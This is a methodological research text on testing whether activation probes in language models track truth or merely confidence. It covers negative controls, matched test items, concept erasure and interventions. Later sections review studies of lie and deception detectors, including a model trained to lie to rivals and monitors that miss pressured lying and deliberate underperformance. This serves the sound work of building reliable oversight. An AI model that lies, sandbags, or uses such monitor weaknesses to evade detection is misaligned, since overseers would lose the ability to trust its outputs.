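A probe on another model is also an unsuitable control for claims about whether a statement is true, because that model may also encode the statement's truth. *Generalized Correctness Models* reports that Qwen2.5-72B was better at predicting correctness when it could see the answers, and attributes this to its greater knowledge of the correct answers. A truth probe could therefore still be tracking truth even if it did no better than a probe on such a model.

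### A probe trained to predict confidence

A control probe trained on the same activations as the original, but to predict a confidence score instead of correctness, tests the suspected confounder more directly. If it predicts correctness about as well as the original probe after adjustment, the original result is weak evidence of anything beyond confidence.

The researcher should not adjust for the same score that the confidence probe was trained to predict. A probe on the final layer could reproduce top token probability almost exactly, including its errors, and adjusting for that score would then leave no signal from the probe. This null result would be little evidence about internal confidence. It would be better to train the probe on another score, such as semantic entropy, and adjust for top token probability.

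Suppose this second probe correlates 0.85 with internal confidence, and the score used for adjustment again has a reliability of 0.8. Its adjusted correlation with correctness would be 0.19, close to the 0.22 of the confidence-only probe from the running example. If the original probe had an adjusted correlation of 0.40 instead, the control would suggest that confidence explains only part of that correlation.

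If a truth signal partly determines the model's confidence, the confidence probe may also track truth. The truth probe and the confidence probe could then predict correctness equally well for that reason. This result would still undermine the evidence for a separate signal, but it would not show that the model lacks a truth signal.

### When a null result is misleading

A control can come out null even when the main result is badly confounded. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, warn that a small bias in the control may accompany a large bias in the main result. This can happen in probe studies when the control label is only weakly related to confidence. Suppose the control label has a correlation of 0.2 with internal confidence, and correctness has a correlation of 0.6. With the same confidence-only probe and a reliability of 0.8, the adjusted correlation would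 be 0.06 for the control and 0.22 for correctness. In a study of 500 items, the result for correctness would be almost five standard errors from zero, but the control would be significant only 28% of the time.

It helps to state how much confounding the control could have missed. In this example, the leftover correlation is about 3.5 times as large for correctness as for the control, so if the control's interval extends up to 0.10, the leftover correlation for correctness could be as high as about 0.35. The control study should be large enough for the interval to exclude any confounding that would matter.

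Some controls, such as text-only classifiers and other models' activations, share only part of the confounding. Suppose the probe being tested correlates 0.9 with its model's internal confidence, and a control probe on another model correlates 0.6 with that confidence because it picks up question difficulty. Their adjusted correlations with correctness would be 0.22 and 0.10. The tested probe would seem to have twice the signal, although neither probe tracks anything but confidence.

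Biases in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose the confidence-only probe's scores also correlate at 0.3 with answer length, and length is unrelated to confidence. If the researcher requires repeated answers to match word for word, longer answers will match less often. Confidence leaves a covariance of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.108, so a correlation of −0.36 between length and repetition would cancel the leftover confounding exactly (0.3 × −0.36 = −0.108). Judging matches by meaning would weaken the link with length and make the control more informative.

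A positive result can also mislead, because it may come from a bias that affects only the control. Using several controls helps if the researcher ranks them beforehand by how well they meet the two conditions. Bots and colleagues caution against averaging controls that disagree, since biases in opposite directions could average to zero.

### Using controls to correct the result

Martijn Schuemie and colleagues developed a way to adjust p-values using many negative controls. The researcher runs the same analysis on every control and fits a normal distribution to the results, allowing for sampling error. This distribution shows how large an association the analysis tends to produce when there is no effect, so the researcher compares the main result with this distribution instead of with zero. Schuemie and colleagues used 37 control drugs in a study of liver injury and 67 in a study of gastrointestinal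 bleeding.

Suppose a probe's adjusted correlation with correctness is 0.22, with a standard error of 0.02. By the usual test, this is 11 standard errors from zero. But suppose the adjusted correlations for 40 control labels have a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.05 after allowing for sampling error. The calibrated statistic is (0.22 − 0.15)/√(0.05² + 0.02²) = 1.3, which gives a p-value of 0.19.

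Calibrating a p-value against negative controls assumes that the bias in the main result comes from the same distribution as the biases in the controls. Researchers can easily produce many labels, but 40 random labels would give results near zero and leave the p-value almost unchanged. The controls need to be related to confidence about as strongly as correctness is. Calibration also makes real signals harder to detect, so a large calibrated p-value does not show that a probe tracks only confidence.

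Another approach is to estimate what would remain if internal confidence were fixed. One version, control outcome calibration, needs only one negative-control outcome. It assumes that the outcome, after removing any effect of the exposure, captures all the confounding between the exposure and the control. Penning de Vries and Groenwold show that ordinary measurement error in the outcome biases the result. Here the outcome is correctness, which is far too crude a measure of internal confidence for the assumption to hold. With the confidence-only probe and the repetition label, the method estimates an effect of about −5 standard deviations of correctness per standard deviation of the probe score, when the true value is zero.

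The paired-control method, also called proximal or double-negative-control inference, uses a control of each kind as a proxy for the unmeasured confounder. Let N be the negative-control outcome, such as repetition, and W the negative-control exposure, such as a confidence probe. If all the relationships are linear, the correlations give two equations:

r(P,Y) = β + γ × r(P,N)

r(W,Y) = β × r(W,P) + γ × r(W,N)

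Here γ converts the confounding seen in N into the confounding expected in Y, and β is the probe's remaining association with correctness when internal confidence is fixed. Solving for β gives

β = [r(P,Y) × r(W,N) − r(W,Y) × r(P,N)] / [r(W,N) − r(W,P) × r(P,N)]

Suppose N correlates 0.6 with internal confidence and W correlates 0.8. For the earlier probe that correlates 0.5 with both confidence and correctness, β = (0.5 × 0.48 − 0.48 × 0.30)/(0.48 − 0.40 × 0.30) = 0.27. A regression on the probe score and internal confidence would give the same value if internal confidence were observable. For the confidence-only probe, β is 0. The method requires no estimate of reliability.

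The method requires the two controls, N and W, to be related to each other only through internal confidence. N must also be related to the probe score only through internal confidence, and W must be related to correctness only through internal confidence and the probe score. W can still share errors with the probe score, so both can come from the same activations. N can share errors with correctness, so both can depend on the same features of a question.

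Familiar wording could still break these rules by raising both the confidence probe's score and the chance that the model repeats its answer. If this raised r(W,N) from 0.48 to 0.58, the estimate for the confidence-only probe would rise from 0 to 0.28. Estimates are also least precise for the probes most in doubt, because the denominator shrinks as a probe follows confidence more closely. The denominator is 0.36 for the first probe in this example and 0.09 for the confidence-only probe.

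Without linearity, the method requires what epidemiologists call a confounding bridge, a function of N and P that reproduces the effect of internal confidence on correctness. It also requires completeness, which roughly means that W must vary with every aspect of internal confidence that matters. If the model's evidence for an answer and its tendency to keep that answer are separate states, one pair of controls usually won't be enough.

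Probe data can meet the assumptions only approximately, and the researcher cannot verify them from a single pair of controls. With two candidates for each control, such as confidence probes trained on different scores and repetition under different kinds of rewording, the researcher can calculate β for all four pairs. If the estimates differ by more than sampling error, at least one pair violates the assumptions. Agreement is some reassurance, though all four estimates could still share a bias, such as one from familiar wording.

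## Building test data in which confidence and the property come apart

All of these methods start with data in which confidence and correctness are correlated, and are meant to remove the contribution of confidence afterwards. A researcher who can choose or build the test items can instead make confidence unrelated to the property from the start.

The formula for the leftover correlation shows why building such test data is stronger than adjusting for confidence. Internal confidence is a confounder only if it is linked to both the probe score (a) and the property (b). If the test items make b zero, the leftover correlation is zero however unreliable the confidence score is, so the researcher doesn't have to measure confidence accurately. Reducing b without eliminating it also helps. In the running example, exact adjustment for a score with a reliability of 0.8 leaves a correlation of 0.22.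 If the test items lower b from 0.6 to 0.1, the same adjustment leaves 0.03, and no adjustment leaves 0.09.

The clearest test uses items that reverse the link between confidence and the property, as misconception questions can. If b is −0.6, a probe that tracks only confidence has an AUROC of about 0.18. The researcher has to freeze the probe before testing it on these items, because a probe trained on them could learn the reversed relation.

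The test data must remove the property's link to the model's internal confidence as well as to the confidence score. Matching right and wrong answers on the score leaves the same 0.22 as adjusting for it. Assigning the property at random is not always enough either. For example, a researcher can complete "The city of Paris is in" with "France" or "Italy" at random, which makes truth unrelated to the topic. But the model processes the statement after this random choice and assigns "France" a higher probability, so truth and probability are still correlated.

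### Four kinds of test item

The simplest design crosses two levels of confidence with the presence or absence of the property. For correctness, the four cells could contain these items:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model is confident | Well-known fact | Popular misconception |
| Model is unsure | Obscure fact, lucky guess | Obscure fact, unlucky guess |

A probe's scores are similar within each row if it tracks only confidence, and within each column if it tracks only correctness. Suppose a probe's average scores are 0.85 and 0.75 in the top row and 0.45 and 0.35 in the bottom row. Confidence moves the score by 0.40 and correctness by 0.10, so the probe mostly tracks confidence, although something related to correctness also affects it. A probe can have a good overall AUROC and still fail on confident answers, so it is useful to report an AUROC for each row.

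Adjusting for confidence requires test data with both right and wrong answers at every confidence level, a condition epidemiologists call positivity. Suppose the model is confident whenever it is right and unsure whenever it is wrong. Every confidence bin then contains only right answers or only wrong ones, so we can't compare the probe's scores on right and wrong answers at the same confidence. The partial correlation between probe score (P) and correctness (Y), controlling for confidence (C), is 0/0, because r(C,Y) is 1 and r(P,Y) equals r(P,C). Adding more items with the same pattern does not help.

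When only one cell is empty, regression software will usually still return an estimate by extending the pattern in the other three. If the example above had no confident wrong answers, a model that adds the effects of confidence and correctness would predict an average score of 0.75 for them. If the probe actually gives them 0.85, it cannot detect confident errors at all, and the data would not show this.

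Confident errors are usually the scarcest items. With 490 right and 10 wrong answers in the top row, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.09, so even a result of 0.65 would not be significant. Adding 40 wrong answers would halve the standard error, but even ten thousand more right answers would barely reduce it.

To get additional examples of confident errors, a researcher can ask the model about misconceptions or plant false information in the prompt. The confident right answers should come from the same source as the errors. If all the errors come from a set of misconceptions and all the right answers from a trivia quiz, a probe can separate them by detecting which set a question came from. If confident errors are still rare, the researcher can limit the claim to the confidence levels where both right and wrong answers occur.

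### Two answers to the same question

Hard questions lower both confidence and accuracy, so it makes sense to hold question difficulty fixed. Kirin's logic-puzzle experiment (November 2026 version) shows how much this can change a result. Each puzzle gives facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown, and the model answers it four times. In the main test, the probe read the first 48 tokens of 412 held-out answers, 45 of them wrong. It scored 0.758, against 0.515 for token confidence, but this lead comes from comparing answers across puzzles, where a probe can succeed by detecting which puzzles are hard.

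Two measures of difficulty, the number of reasoning steps a puzzle needs and the length of its text, reached 0.686 on the same answers. Kirin then generated 1,164 harder puzzles and fixed the analysis in advance. The new baseline combined token confidence with six facts about each puzzle, including which option was correct. The baseline scored 0.681 and the probe scored 0.683. Using both gave 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. With token confidence as the only baseline, the probe's gain on these puzzles would have been 0.153.

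The near tie cannot show whether the probe picks up anything besides difficulty. Comparing answers to the same puzzle is a better test. The held-out data contained 73 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, from 43 puzzles. The probe gave the right answer the higher score in 74% of pairs (interval 64% to 83%), and the baseline did so in 52%.

Comparing two answers to the same question controls for everything they share, including the question's topic, wording and difficulty, and the correct option, with no need to measure them. It does not control for what varies between answers, such as the model's words, its pace and its confidence in a particular line of reasoning.

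Confidence can still vary between answers to the same question, and that variation could matter a good deal. Suppose 75% of the variance in internal confidence lies between questions, and everything else that affects the probe score and correctness varies from answer to answer. Holding the question fixed then has the same effect as adjusting with L = 0.75. The confidence-only probe from the running example would still have a correlation of 0.25 with correctness and would rank the right answer higher in about 64% of pairs. Kirin's 74% is higher, but its interval extends down to about 64%.

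In 78% of the 237 pairs in Kirin's harder set, the right answer stated its conclusion later than the wrong one. The probe ranked the right answer higher in 76% of those pairs, but in only 52% of the others. The probe may therefore detect that the model is reaching a conclusion early. Kirin ran this check after seeing the main result, so this explanation still needs to be tested on new data.

A simple classifier that used only word frequencies in the puzzle and the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, ranking the right answer higher in 75% of the 73 pairs. A fine-tuned language model given the same text did so in 72%. The probe's signal could still come from a state inside the model that also shapes its words, but these pairs give no evidence that the probe uses information missing from the text.

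The comparison also uses only questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, so it excludes errors the model makes every time. The result has not carried over to other settings so far. The probe ranked the right answer higher in 53% of 253 pairs on school mathematics and in 57% of 102 pairs on a related model, but both intervals include 50%.

### Planting errors in matched contexts

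A researcher can write both members of each pair instead of waiting for the model to produce both kinds of answer. In the arithmetic problems of Goel and colleagues, for example, each context with a planted error has a counterpart with the correct result and the same question, number of steps and next prompt. Difficulty therefore cannot explain how a probe tells the two versions apart.

In all five model set-ups, the best probe on the last token had an AUROC of at least 0.985, while the best of six confidence scores had an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.69. A probe that picked up only what those scores measure could not have done so well. The researchers decided which contexts contained an error, so they did not need to worry about how the errors arose.

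The versions still differ in the planted value. Goel and colleagues used five kinds of error, such as adding one, multiplying by ten or changing the unit, and they note that digits, units, size and length can all correlate with the label. They therefore trained the probe on four kinds and tested it on the fifth. The AUROC stayed above 0.91 for every held-out kind and every model, so the probe did not depend on cues specific to one kind of error. It could still use a cue common to all five, such as correct results tending to be rounder numbers. A text-only control would help check this.

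They also point out that the probe was at chance on the last token before the model's first layer, and conclude that the signal comes from computation. This is weaker evidence than it seems. The last token is the same in both versions, so its initial vector cannot differ. The token can first take in information from the planted value, including surface cues, in the first layer, and most of the signal appeared there.

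The probes predicted wrong final answers at near-chance levels (AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.53). These estimates are probably imprecise, because the standard models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems even with correct contexts, and planted errors lowered this by 4 to 8 percentage points. Still, the results give no evidence that a probe for errors in the context could monitor for wrong answers.

### Truth against text probability

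One objection to early truth probes was that they might only separate probable text from improbable text. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built datasets to test this. For statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. Inserting "not" made the correlation negative, because the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in", so the false statement is the more probable one. The correlation was −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated translations of Spanish words.

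Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on text with no factual content that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These probes did well on datasets where truth and probability were positively correlated, but worse than chance where the correlation was negative. Probes trained on true and false statements generalised much better in the larger models, especially when the training data included both statements and their opposites. This is good evidence that the larger models encode something related to truth beyond how plausible the text is.

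A model may have a reason to learn to distinguish true statements from false ones. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on text in which true statements appeared with other true statements, and false with false. The model first memorised facts and later learned to separate true from false, which helped it predict the text that followed. In such text, though, truth also correlates with the reliability of the source.

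A model's confidence can mean the probability it gives to a text or the probability it gives to the text being true. A model can give a low probability to the words "Paris is not in Italy" and still give a high probability to the statement being true. Marks and Tegmark chose simple statements that the models were very likely to classify correctly, so their data contain few false statements that a model would classify as true. On these data, a probe that tracks the model's classification would do as well as one that tracks truth. Marks and Tegmark also note that they cannot separate truth from being commonly believed or verifiable.

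### Errors that come from recalled associations

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) collected errors from the missing cell. They asked two models to complete 12,293 factual prompts and divided the wrong answers into two groups. The first contains errors such as completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", where the model is probably using a real association between the two names. The second contains guesses, such as a birthplace for a person the model knows nothing about.

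To tell the two kinds of error apart, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the subject of the prompt and measured how much its output probabilities changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The table shows how well different methods separated each kind of error from correct answers in that model.

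| Method | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's activations | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge rather than whether the answer is true. The results for associated errors support this, because the probes lost most of their accuracy on these errors, and the model was about as confident in them as in its correct answers.

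The last-token probe still scored 0.69 where the answer's probability was at chance. This could be a weak truth signal, but the probe may instead measure internal confidence more accurately than a single probability does. It might also be using the kind of question, if some facts, such as birthplaces, attract more associated errors than others. Comparing answers within each kind of question would test that. The study covers only short factual completions and did not measure the models' stated confidence.

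An overall AUROC would hide most of a probe's weakness on associated errors. Only 16% of LLaMA's errors were associated, so a probe that scored 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on associated ones would score 0.89 on the natural mix. Associated errors made up about 29% of errors on the most popular subjects but only about 1% on the least popular, so a monitor tested on obscure facts could do worse on the topics people usually ask about.

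### Lie detectors and other confounders

Cells can be missing from the training data as well as the test data. If two properties have the same label on every training item, nothing in training favours one over the other. *The Truth Was Never Gone* calls this perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally but flip for a rival. The true bit therefore always equals the required answer with allies and always differs from it with rivals, so on rival prompts a probe's AUROCs for the two labels must add up to 1.

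One Gemma-2-9B model, trained by reward to play the game, lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a truth probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, while a probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The true bit could still be decoded, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

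Training on both kinds of trial used about twice as many examples, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of separating the labels. This training also needs labelled lies, which may not exist for a model that nobody has caught lying. Because the prompt states the bit, the probe may detect a retained copy of the prompt instead of anything like a belief.

Testing on more ally trials would not have exposed the problem. In an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly under the same prompt, but one scored 0.080 on rival trials and the other 0.986.

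*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* looks for the same weakness in published probes. Its three confounder tests separate truth from likelihood, from a character's beliefs and from obedience. The likelihood test is a quiz that rewards false answers until the model assigns them a higher probability than true ones. In the belief test, the model plays a character who privately thinks that 7 × 6 = 13 but may answer either way. In the obedience test, the prompt requires a format such as square brackets, but the right answer appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets.

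The study also uses 1,486 questions on which characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician contradict the facts. At first, true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and false ones followed the character's prompt, so the prompt alone revealed the label. The researchers then placed both answers after the character's prompt. These are the AUROCs for several probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

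| Training data for the probe | Separate prompts | Character's prompt for both | Likelihood test | Belief test | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Role-play with honest and deceptive characters | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
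| Statements, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three confounder tests. The score of the probe that uses "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328 when the prompt no longer revealed the label, even though the probe did very well on the likelihood and belief tests.

The last row is the study's own probe. A third of its training items are questions with an instruction such as "always answer No" when the right answer is yes. The true answer disobeys the prompt in those items and obeys it in the rest. Truth and obedience still correlate across the training data, but the data include all four combinations of true or false and obedient or disobedient answers, so training can separate truth from obedience.

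As the paper acknowledges, the perfect scores on the confounder tests are unsurprising because the training data target those confounders. The 0.976 result is stronger evidence because the training data contained no such characters. But all the questions are single-turn, and the models have at most 70 billion parameters.

The confounder tests also lack some combinations of the property and the confounder. In the obedience test, every right answer breaks the format rule, so a probe that detects broken rules would get a perfect score. One probe, made by contrasting "Yes" and "No" as replies to "Are you being deceptive?", scored 0.956 on that test and 0.000 on the belief test. A good score is therefore stronger evidence that a probe tracks truth when the probe also succeeds on ordinary data, where truth and obedience go together.

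Passing all three tests does not rule out other confounders. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three, but it scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. The paper concludes that further confounders probably remain.

### Honest answers that look deceptive

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published two deception probes that later researchers have often tested, one trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions and the other on role-play. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested both probes on examples that look deceptive but that the researchers labeled honest. These included sarcasm, games of "wrong answers only", characters with limited knowledge such as a medieval peasant, and requests to recite or translate someone else's lie. The probes often flagged these examples as deceptive, which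 suggests that they respond more to the framing or to false content than to an intent to deceive.

The tests contain only honest examples, so they measure false alarms but not how well the probes rank deceptive answers above honest ones. An unusual prompt could raise every score and cause many false alarms without changing that ranking. Adding deceptive answers in the same settings, such as a translator who deliberately mistranslates, would show whether the false alarms come from a shift in all scores or from poor ranking.

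The two studies also define lying differently. Gupta and colleagues label a medieval peasant's false statement honest because the character doesn't know it is false. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* labels a medieval physician's false statement a lie because it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. A probe that passes one test on such items will tend to fail the other. Before assigning items to cells, a researcher therefore has to decide whether the property being tested is falsehood, contradiction of the model's usual view, or intent to mislead.

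The original probes can still be useful despite these failures, because a probe that tracks a confounder can catch lies when the confounder occurs alongside them. The probe trained on truthful and dishonest replies scored 0.032 on the obedience test but 0.901 on the characters. Gupta and colleagues accept that limited evidence can justify monitoring a model.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) show more clearly where the instruction-based probe works. On Gemma 2 9B, it scored 0.984 on a game with an explicit instruction to lie in the prompt and 0.842 on disinformation, but 0.374 when the model lied under pressure about facts it knew. The probe had scored more than 0.96 on insider trading and on deliberate underperformance in earlier tests, but it scored only 0.518 on underperformance in the new ones.

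Training with instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the score from 0.374 to 0.697. Choosing the best instructions for each of ten datasets raised the average from 0.689 to 0.797, but the higher figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the instructions after seeing the results. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that an organisation decide which kind of deception worries it most and use a probe matched to it. This is sensible advice for an engineer, but a matched probe still needs testing for confounders before anyone calls it a general deception detector.

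### What built data cost

Balanced test data do not show how a monitor will perform in use. Suppose a monitor flags 40% of confident wrong answers, 80% of unsure wrong answers, 5% of confident right answers and 30% of unsure right answers. If the test set has equal numbers of all four groups, 77% of the flagged answers are wrong. But if 2% of answers in use are confident and wrong, 3% are unsure and wrong, 90% are confident and right, and 5% are unsure and right, only 35% of the flagged answers are wrong. A researcher can estimate this second figure from balanced data by weighting each group by how often it occurs in use, provided that the monitor flags the same share of each group there.

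A probe's results may not stay the same outside the constructed data, because constructed items are often unusual. Few users ask a model to put wrong sums in square brackets or reward it for false answers. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a probe trained on both allies and rivals ranked the truth perfectly when the prompt stated the secret bit. When the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, the same probe's score fell as low as 0.282, although new probes trained on that task reached 1.000. A probe can therefore be specific to its training task even when that task properly separates the labels.

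Each new contrast can also introduce a confounder. Negating a statement reverses the relation between truth and probability, but it also adds the word "not". Instructing the model to answer wrongly separates truth from obedience, but a probe could learn to reverse its score when that instruction is present. Comparing two answers to the same question holds difficulty constant, but one answer may reach its conclusion sooner.

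It helps to separate confidence from the property in several unrelated ways and to keep at least one of them out of training. For example, a researcher could train on negated statements and planted errors, then test on misconceptions. A probe that relies on the word "not" or on the form of the planted errors will probably fail that test. The test should also include an ordinary sample of the model's answers, with results reported for each cell, even if the sample contains only a few confident errors.

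## Removing or changing confidence inside the model

Besides using better test items, a researcher with access to the activations can change the model's internal state in two ways. First, they can remove the part of the activations that predicts confidence and retrain the probe on what is left. If the new probe still separates right answers from wrong ones, the removed part cannot fully explain the separation. Second, they can raise or lower the model's confidence while holding fixed the property the probe is meant to track, and check whether the original probe's score changes.

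### Erasing a confidence score

Activations may still predict the confidence score C after we train a linear probe for C and delete its direction. If w is the probe's weight vector, the deletion replaces each activation vector h with h − (w·h / w·w)w, and the probe then gives every answer the same score. Suppose there are only two activations, h₁ and h₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. If C has a correlation of 0.6 with h₁ and 0.3 with h₂, the best linear prediction of C uses only h₁, because adding h₂ doesn't improve it. Deleting the probe's direction therefore removes h₁ but leaves h₂, which still has a correlation of 0.3 with C.

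*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, solves this problem. Let c be the list of covariances between each activation and C, and let Ĉ be the best linear prediction of C from the activations. The erased activations are

r(h) = h − c × (Ĉ − mean of C) / Var(Ĉ)

In the example, this sets h₁ to 0 and replaces h₂ with h₂ − 0.5h₁. The covariance of the new h₂ with C is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0 (taking C to have variance 1).

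After erasure, every activation and every weighted sum of activations has zero covariance with C, so a linear regression cannot predict C better than always guessing its mean. For class labels, such as confidence bins, *LEACE* proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess under any convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression. The formula gives the linear map that achieves this with the smallest average change to the activations. The guarantee is exact for the data used to compute the covariances and approximate for new data.

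*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the guarantee does not cover AUROC. Suppose a linear score is 0 for every low-confidence answer, 1 for three quarters of the high-confidence answers and −3 for the rest. Both groups have a mean of 0, so they satisfy the condition for erasure, but the score ranks a random high-confidence answer above a low-confidence one 75% of the time.

Erasure alone can also make the retrained probe look especially good at detecting confident errors. After erasure, the overall covariance between the probe's score and C is zero. If right answers have higher values of both, then among answers with the same correctness, the probe's score must on average fall as C rises. Confident errors will therefore tend to get lower scores than unsure errors.

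### The measured score and internal confidence

Erasure removes the confidence score C, which is an imperfect measure of internal confidence U. Suppose the activations contain U and the familiarity of the wording, F, which are unrelated and each have variance 1. If C = 0.89U + 0.45F, its reliability is 0.8. Erasing C leaves the combination that is uncorrelated with it, 0.45U − 0.89F, which still has a correlation of 0.45 with U. If U has a correlation of 0.6 with correctness and F does not predict it, the retrained probe will have a correlation of 0.27 with correctness, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.65. No linear probe can now recover C, as erasure guarantees, but the retrained probe's remaining ability to predict correctness comes entirely from internal confidence.

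Erasure works better when the errors in C are absent from the activations, as with errors that come from which answers the researcher happened to sample when computing semantic entropy. Each activation's covariance with C is then a fixed multiple of its covariance with U, so making one zero also makes the other zero. Binning and partial correlation don't have this advantage, and neither does the simpler method of regressing each activation on C and keeping the residual, because that subtracts the noisy score itself. In the example, if F were noise outside the activations, LEACE would leave a correlation of 0 with correctness and the residual method would leave 0.27.

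Top token probability comes directly from the final activations, so most of its errors are probably somewhere in the model. Erasing several scores at once helps. In the example, adding a second score with the same reliability but a different source of error reduces the leftover correlation from 0.27 to 0.20. Adding scores helps less when they share a source of error, such as familiarity with the topic.

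The researcher should erase C at the layer that the probe reads, because later layers can restore what an earlier erasure removed. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE on the output of one block to erase a measure of how extended an object is. After the next attention step, a linear probe could recover the measure nearly as well as it could without the erasure.

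### Nonlinear readers and leakage

Information about confidence can remain in the activations even when their covariance with confidence is zero. If one activation equals C, another equals C², and C is symmetric around zero, the two are uncorrelated, so erasing C leaves C² untouched. A nonlinear probe can then use C² to recover how far each answer's confidence is from the middle. A linear correctness probe can also use C² if the relationship between accuracy and confidence is curved. Erasing membership in ten confidence bins, instead of a single confidence value, removes up to nine directions and accounts for much of this curvature.

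Steier (2026), in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, gives an example from chemistry, using models that predict the properties of molecules. He wanted to know how much their activations encode about a molecule's shape beyond its composition, meaning which atoms it contains and in what proportions. To remove composition, he regressed the activations on it and kept the residuals. As a check, he tried to predict average atomic mass, which depends only on composition, from the residuals. Ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, had an R² of about −0.003, no better than guessing the mean. Boosted decision trees had an R² between 0.68 and 0.95 on the same residuals, depending on the model.

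Steier explains that the regression removed only the linear part of composition, and the trees used the remaining nonlinear part. Subtracting a confounder can also introduce it into the data, which may be a second cause.

*Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023) shows how this happens. Suppose a feature is always 0 or 1 and averages 0.50 in one group and 0.52 in another. Subtracting each group's average gives values of −0.50 and 0.50 in the first group and −0.52 and 0.48 in the second. The averages are now equal, but a decision tree can identify every item's group from its exact value.

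In their main clinical example, Hamdan and colleagues predicted attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder from 6,016 speech features in 126 people. A random forest had an AUROC of 0.71, which rose to 0.86 after they regressed out age, sex, education and a depression score. They then shuffled each feature among people, which destroys any real information about the diagnosis, and regressed out only the depression score. The AUROC was still 0.84. That performance must have come from the depression score, which the regression had leaked into the features.

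They found no such leakage with linear models. LEACE also avoids this problem because, once fitted, it computes the erased activations from the original activations alone, so it cannot add new information. Steier's method subtracts each molecule's actual composition, so leakage could explain part of the trees' success. Shuffling the activations before the subtraction would help test for this leakage, although Hamdan and colleagues show that the check can miss some of it.

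Steier's best evidence comes from 38,784 pairs of molecules with identical formulas. He used a linear classifier to predict which molecule in each pair had the larger energy gap between two of its electron orbitals, and it was right for 66.5% to 94.6% of pairs, depending on the model. Because both molecules in a pair have exactly the same composition, this result doesn't depend on how completely he removed composition. Probe researchers cannot hold internal confidence fixed in this way.

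### When erasure removes the property too

If truth and confidence are strongly correlated, removing the directions that predict confidence also removes information about truth. Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, measure a similar loss in automated quality scores. These scores can depend on surface features such as length, so auditors sometimes subtract the part that such features predict. In a simulation where quality and the surface feature were unrelated, subtraction raised the score's AUROC for quality from 0.783 to 0.951. When their correlation was 0.8, subtraction lowered the AUROC from 0.933 to 0.737. Cases where subtraction was equally harmful passed every check that Weon and Kang ran beforehand.

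They found the same effect with real computer code. They kept the programs fixed but changed which ones they sampled, so that correct programs were increasingly likely to be the ones with comments. Three language models judged the code as accurately as before, but subtracting the format component now lowered their accuracy in paired comparisons by 27 to 33 percentage points when the link between correctness and comments was strongest. As with binning, a probe that gives a null result after erasure may still have tracked truth.

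Testing the erased probe only on confident errors and unsure right answers can be misleading. Among these items, higher confidence goes with wrong answers, so subtracting anything correlated with confidence tends to improve the results. In one of Weon and Kang's simulations, the original score did not depend on the surface feature at all, yet subtraction raised its AUROC from 0.903 to 0.987 on the items where the surface feature was misleading. Overall, its AUROC fell from 0.973 to 0.748. Reports of erasure tests should therefore include results for both the misleading items and the full set.

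Balanced data reduce the damage. When Weon and Kang included every program both with and without comments, subtraction greatly reduced the effect of comments and changed the gap between correct and faulty code by less than 0.01. A probe researcher can similarly fit the eraser on items where confidence and correctness are unrelated. This doesn't help if the model's truth signal determines its confidence, because the two remain correlated inside the model.

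### Predicted responses to an intervention

In an intervention test, the researcher freezes the probe, changes the model's state and records how the probe score responds. The table shows the expected result if the probe tracks confidence, the property or both.

| Change | Tracks confidence | Tracks the property | Tracks both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise confidence, keep the property fixed | Score rises | No change | Score rises |
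| Add the property, keep confidence fixed | No change | Score rises | Score rises |
| Raise confidence and remove the property | Score rises | Score falls | Depends on which has more weight |
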